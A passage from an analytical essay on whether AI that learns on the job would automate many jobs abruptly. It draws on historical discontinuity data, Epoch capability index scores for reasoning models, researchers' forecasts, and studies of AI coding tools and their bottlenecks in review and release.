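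AI Impacts argues that copying an AI system would not by itself create a sudden jump. Once a company has developed one capable system, it can run many copies cheaply, but that is true of all software. A new audio player usually replaces a slightly worse one, so distributing it widely changes little. Copies of an AI worker would have a dramatic effect only if that worker was already much better than its predecessor.

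#### Whether investment smooths out the gains

Another argument for a jump is that steady progress can cross a "payoff threshold", as when gradually improving boats suddenly become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that early investment would prevent a jump in value for money, using the example of a faster gun.

If that is right, measures close to what people want should jump less often than measures of a single feature. AI Impacts sorted the trends in its historical study by type, which allows a rough test.

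| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A product's overall performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Overall performance jumped far less often than single features did, as the reply predicts. But the comparison includes only six performance trends, and investment is not the only possible reason for the difference. A single feature can also jump because designers sacrifice other features for it. For example, the *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds.

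Individual cases give mixed support. AI Impacts uses the example of nuclear weapons, which the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion developing. However, Grace points out that scientists recognised the possibility only after it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, so nobody could have invested gradually beforehand. The Atlantic telegraph is a counterexample. Crowds celebrated the first cable in the streets, so people knew it was valuable, but the second working cable took another eight years, mostly for lack of support.

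AI developers have plenty of money and can see the value of on-the-job learning. They already pay for training environments that provide some of its benefits before AI can learn on the job, though only for widely shared skills. Gains from large, common tasks should therefore arrive gradually, while gains from small, local tasks arrive later and perhaps together.

### Reasoning models as a test case

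Buterin's example of a "magic trick" was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a way to estimate how far the technique moved AI ahead of its trend. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3.3 points a year. In the table published with Epoch AI's analysis of the trend, o1-preview scored 135.2. The full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. The size of the jump depends heavily on the trend used for comparison.

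| Trend, continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Points a year | o1-preview ahead by | o1 ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.3 | 16 months | 39 months |
| Epoch's estimate before April 2024 | 8 | 5 months | 12 months |
| Epoch's estimate after April 2024 | 15 | 1 month | 4 months |

The estimates of 8 and 15 points come from Epoch AI, which extended the index back to December 2021 and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The jump looks small in the last row partly because Epoch calculated that row's trend from data that include these same models. None of the figures comes close to ten years, so AI Impacts would not have counted reasoning models as a discontinuity.

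The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7, and the lower end is no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The same table probably misdates Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.3, to May 2024. A later Epoch table gives a very similar score to a version released in late September 2024, after o1-preview. If the May date were correct, o1-preview's lead over the trend would shrink to about three months.

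#### A jump or a faster trend

Epoch AI describes a change of pace, with the best score growing 90% faster from April 2024. That was five months before the release of o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration if the date is right. But the date may be too early. If scores jumped in September, a trend line that can change slope but cannot jump would have to start rising faster before then to fit them.

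Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of trend line by how well each predicted later results. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for a faster trend is stronger than the evidence for a jump.

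The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, a machine-learning test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Still, the new method may have brought a jump mainly in work that suited it. A method of continual learning could likewise help first in jobs where feedback is quick and clear.

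Ordinary models roughly matched the first reasoning model, o1-preview, within three months. Epoch AI gives scores of 134.3 for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and 135.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash from December, and classes neither as a reasoning model. A few days later, o1 scored much higher. Rivals then copied the reasoning approach. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone could download, scored 139.3 in January 2025.

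This fits Patel's picture of a modest first version followed by quick copying, but the second version came after three months, much sooner than his five to ten years would suggest. It also fits a pattern Grace noticed in historical data. Of 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as at least one of those changes. If continual learning follows this pattern, the faster progress after its first appearance could matter more than the initial jump.

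#### Whether paid work jumped too

Paid work changed more slowly than the index. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, more than a year after o1-preview, the best agent could do only 2.5% of its freelance projects to a professional standard. Reasoning models had therefore raised that share by at most 2.5 percentage points. At Anthropic, too, most of the rise in AI-written code came after February 2025.

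Both measures eventually rose steeply, so reasoning may have been necessary for the later gains. But developers also had to build agents that could use tools and keep working for hours. Patel says models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If continual learning followed the same course, an impressive first version might come a year or more before any large effect on employment. The delay would be shorter if continual learning were the last missing ability, because developers would have less to add.

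### Predictions for continual learning

Prominent AI researchers and executives disagree widely about when continual learning will be solved. Transformer quotes several forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August that his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", without giving a date. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change in the algorithms and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

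Amodei and Douglas work for a company that would profit from solving the problem, and they may know of unpublished results, either of which could explain their optimism. Karpathy's estimate is hard to turn into a date because the necessary papers might appear in one year or in ten. Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028 and Patel's by 2032 are easier to check, although Patel's forecast sets a demanding standard.

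If Douglas's prediction means a released model that keeps learning in its weights, it had not come true by October 2026, since Mint still described released models as frozen that month. Only a release in the last months of the year could have made it true in this sense. Test results were not much more encouraging. The best agent on *Continual Learning Exam* completed fewer than a quarter of the test's series of related assignments.

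The looser sense is harder to judge because "satisfying" has no agreed test. Agents with good notes and long context windows already improve somewhat from one task to the next, and some users may find that satisfying enough. Douglas and Patel could both claim to be right if a makeshift product came out in 2026, Douglas because continual learning had arrived and Patel because the first version was weak.

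## Whether many jobs would then be automated at once

Suppose developers give AI the ability to learn on the job, whether by Kokotajlo's date of 2028 or Patel's of 2032. Many jobs would become automatable at that point only if AI already met their other requirements. Employment would change quickly only if firms could also put the systems to work within a year or two. Experience in software suggests that removing one obstacle soon exposes another. There is a stronger case that firms could deploy the systems quickly, but it applies mainly to AI that can do a whole job.

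### Patel's expectation of further missing abilities

In December 2025, Patel predicted that developers would have made significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but that he would then be saying AI also needed "X, Y, and Z" before it could earn trillions of dollars. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers have since made great progress on what he had thought were the main obstacles, which were general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, yet most knowledge workers still have their jobs. He concludes that work requires more than he had realised, and he expects to keep finding further requirements.

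This prediction is hard to reconcile with the "huge discontinuity" he forecast six months earlier. Both predictions could be right if the systems of 2030 still learn much less well than people, since he thinks human-level learning may come later. But if X, Y and Z are separate abilities, on-the-job learning could arrive with little visible effect on employment, as the bundle model showed.

Patel's prediction is hard to test because he does not say what the other missing abilities are. He also bases the prediction on only a few past disappointments, which cannot show whether continual learning is the last obstacle or one of many.

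Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* notes that general-purpose robots have lagged behind software, so AI might automate much of the work people can do from home before it takes over physical jobs. Patel thinks a system that learned as people do would solve most of robotics too, but manufacturers would still have to build the robots, which takes longer than copying software.

### What happened when AI made code cheap

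Removing one obstacle to automation can leave others in place. In software, for example, AI has made writing code much cheaper, but a firm still has to check the code, turn it into a product and find people who want to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before the company merges it into the main code. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

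The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for other changes at the company, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this increase came from AI. The main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the true effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The extra pull requests seem to contain real work, since the median size of a pull request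 rose from 35 lines to 61.

Review then became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

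Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as a growing amount of code that nobody at the company understands.

#### From code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects of AI further, to the release of finished software. (Demirer also worked on the model of chained tasks.) They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with people who seemed not to use AI at the time would have been less reliable, because many of those people may have been using it privately.

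The table combines the effects of three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, some agents work alongside the developer, and others take an assignment and work alone.

| Output | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
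| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves.

People did not use more software as a result. The researchers also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have had trouble finding them. Faster programming alone could not fix either problem.

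#### Why lifting one constraint adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing. They chose the model's two main numbers to fit the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of A, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

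g = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code increases output at the next stage by 43%. Applying the formula to all five steps from lines of code to releases gives only 8% more releases, and even unlimited code would give only about 9% more. But if AI doubled both the amount of code and the effective effort at every later stage, releases would double.

The researchers call the model highly stylised. It holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time checking it. Agents also did better at the middle stages than the formula predicts, probably because they help with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on later stages.

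A missing ability that mattered at only one stage would therefore add little to finished work once AI gained it. On-the-job learning could add much more, because it should help at most stages. An agent that knew a company's code and its colleagues' preferences would write changes that needed less checking, and it could also check other people's changes. The software studies are weaker evidence against a jump caused by such a broadly useful ability, because they measured tools that left people in charge of several stages.

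#### Demand and the number of workers

A small increase in finished output could still mean a large fall in employment. If AI let each developer produce 30% more releases, and the firm wanted no more releases than before, it would need 23% fewer developers. A manager who looked only at commits might think the firm needed 64% fewer.

Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time on strategy, and lower prices might bring in more clients. But if clients did not want more legal work, firms would need fewer lawyers. The flat use of new apps is discouraging for developers who sell to the public. The marketplace data don't include software that companies write for their own use, so they are little evidence about how much of it is being used.

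### The case for fast deployment

Past technologies usually took a long time to spread. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* notes that agriculture took thousands of years and industry took centuries. Each transition was faster than the last, and the essay's guess is that the transition to machine intelligence will take decades.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, thinks AGI should be compared with people instead. He argues that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do to fit in. A reader commenting on the essay on technological transitions makes the same comparison. Someone who thinks of AI as a new technology would expect it to take decades to integrate, while someone who thinks of it as an educated immigrant would expect it to integrate much faster.

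Firms can employ an immigrant engineer quickly because they have already organised their work around people. She can join a meeting, ask what an unclear instruction means and answer for her decisions. Byrnes's comparison is persuasive for an AI system that can do all this, but it assumes that no other ability is missing. Skilled immigrants also face barriers, such as having to requalify as surgeons. And they arrive a few at a time, whereas millions of AI workers might become available in the same month.

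Patel argues that AI workers would be easier to hire than people. A new one could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and immediately copy the skills of the company's other AI workers. Employers also find it hard to tell which applicants are good, and a bad hire is expensive. A company that already had a good AI worker could start another copy of it without taking that risk.

This advantage begins only after the firm has found a good AI worker. Copies share the same faults, so a mistake that one human accountant might make could appear in every set of accounts at once. A careful firm would therefore test the first copy for much longer than it would test a new employee, but could then add more copies quickly.

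#### Aschenbrenner's integration argument

Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" argument gives another reason to expect a jump, because drop-in remote workers may arrive before firms have finished integrating weaker systems. In Situational Awareness, he writes only that it seems plausible that "the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling", where schlep means the tedious work of integration. He does not predict that firms will skip the weaker systems altogether, although a firm that expected a much better system within a year would have a reason to wait.

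Unfinished integration may have a fairly small effect. Suppose that weaker AI systems could eventually save firms 20% of their spending on office wages, but firms integrate them so slowly that savings rise by only five percentage points a year. After two years, firms are saving 10%. A drop-in worker then arrives that needs no integration and saves 60%, so savings jump by 50 points. If firms had integrated the weaker systems immediately, savings would have jumped by 40 points. The delay therefore accounts for only one-fifth of the jump, and the rest comes from what the drop-in worker can do.

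The software company's experience partly supports Aschenbrenner. It was eager to use AI and put no limit on spending, yet it took ten months to approach its target and had to change how it reviewed code. Little evidence yet supports his other assumption, that a drop-in worker would need hardly any of this effort.

### What copies could share

Patel pointed out in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that AI workers could pool their experience, whereas a human employee's mostly stays with her. Beren Millidge later suggested to him that specialised agents might do different jobs and bring back what they had learned, which developers would train into a central model in batches. An improved model could then reach every employer on the same day, so firms would automate closer together in time.

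Patel notes that all copies of a model are about equally capable, whereas the best human knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value. AI that matched the median employee might therefore change less than expected. But once AI matched the best employees, a firm could fill every job with a worker that good.

Pooling would bring diminishing returns, as Patel's example of a million AI consultants illustrates. This limits how much AI workers would improve as their numbers grew, but it would not necessarily slow deployment. A developer could let a few thousand copies learn the common parts of a job and then offer a well-trained version to everyone.

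Pooling what copies learn would help least with knowledge that matters to only one employer. A million AI consultants working elsewhere could not teach a new copy which of a client's managers has the final say. If Patel is right that most jobs depend heavily on such knowledge, each copy would still have to learn a lot on its own.

#### Confidentiality

Some employers would not allow their AI workers to share what they learn. If two drug companies used the same system, each would want to learn from the other's failed experiments but keep its own private. Separate weights for each customer would protect this information, but they would cost more to run and prevent the AI workers from pooling what they learn across companies.

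A developer might share only general skills, such as how to use a common program, but it would have to convince customers that no secrets had entered the shared weights. This is difficult because nobody can read weights like a document. Hospitals and law firms would be especially hard to persuade because they have legal duties to protect patients and clients.

This restriction matters most for professional knowledge that many firms could use but each keeps confidential, and less for details specific to one workplace, which would not help other employers.

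#### The cost of learning and running

If learning from few examples needs a lot of computing power, as Greenblatt warned it might, firms would first use AI learners in highly paid jobs.

Judging by current tools, costs can rise quickly without becoming unaffordable. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer meanwhile rose to only about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 a month is about 5% of a $200,000 salary.

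One company can increase its spending on computing twentyfold in nine months because even the increased amount is a small share of the total supply. If most employers tried to do the same, they would compete for a limited number of chips. The price of computing would rise, and many firms would have to wait even if the AI system could already do their work.

#### Responsibility for mistakes

Firms would also need to know who pays when an AI worker makes a serious mistake. Employers are usually responsible for their human staff's mistakes too, but insurers have long experience of how often accountants and engineers make them, and would have no such record for a new AI system. If the system kept learning, its behaviour might also change after the insurer had assessed it. Some firms might therefore keep a person to check and sign the work, which would preserve part of the job. Regulation could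 also delay automation in medicine and law, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged.

### Whether firms or AI systems cause slow adoption

In December 2025, Patel argued that AI was not yet providing much value to firms outside programming because it lacked the abilities of human workers. He dismissed as "cope" the idea that it was already good enough and firms were slow to use it. Companies hire people all the time, he said, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do the same work. If he is right, the slow adoption of existing systems is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a much more capable one. They would be slow to use that system too if inertia is the main problem.

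The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI's shortcomings are the main obstacle to adoption, people should quickly start using it for work it does well, and use it more when better models appear. If inertia within firms is the main obstacle, adoption should rise slowly even after large improvements in AI, and firms that overcome their inertia should gain a clear advantage over the rest.

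Programmers fit the first prediction. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of coding agents grew with major model releases, and they attribute this growth mainly to better models. They also cite a study of the programming tool Cursor, which found that users sent its agents 44% more messages per week after new models came out in late 2025. The increase was concentrated in more complex tasks, which suggests that people had been waiting for models that could handle them.

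The history of computing gives some support to the other explanation. He and colleagues note that firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganised their work and developed new skills.

The company with the doubling target is ambiguous evidence for inertia. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and it took about nine months of use to double. They may have needed that time to learn how to use the tools, but the models also improved during those months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes but could not. When they tested their method on a made-up model release in August 2025, it found as large an effect as it did for real releases.

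The comparison of old and new code is similarly ambiguous. AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Older code may be harder to fit into new ways of working, which is a kind of inertia. It may also depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, in which case an AI system that learned on the job would do much better. The newer code also used more modern technology, which could explain the gap on its own.

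Firms have been slow to adopt AI partly because it doesn't learn on the job as a new employee does, so they have to redesign their procedures to use it. A system that did learn on the job would remove some of this work. Adoption would therefore probably be faster than it has been so far, at least in office jobs where mistakes do little harm and employers already keep good digital records. Better learning would not remove the delay where firms still had to settle who was responsible for mistakes or whose data the system could learn from.
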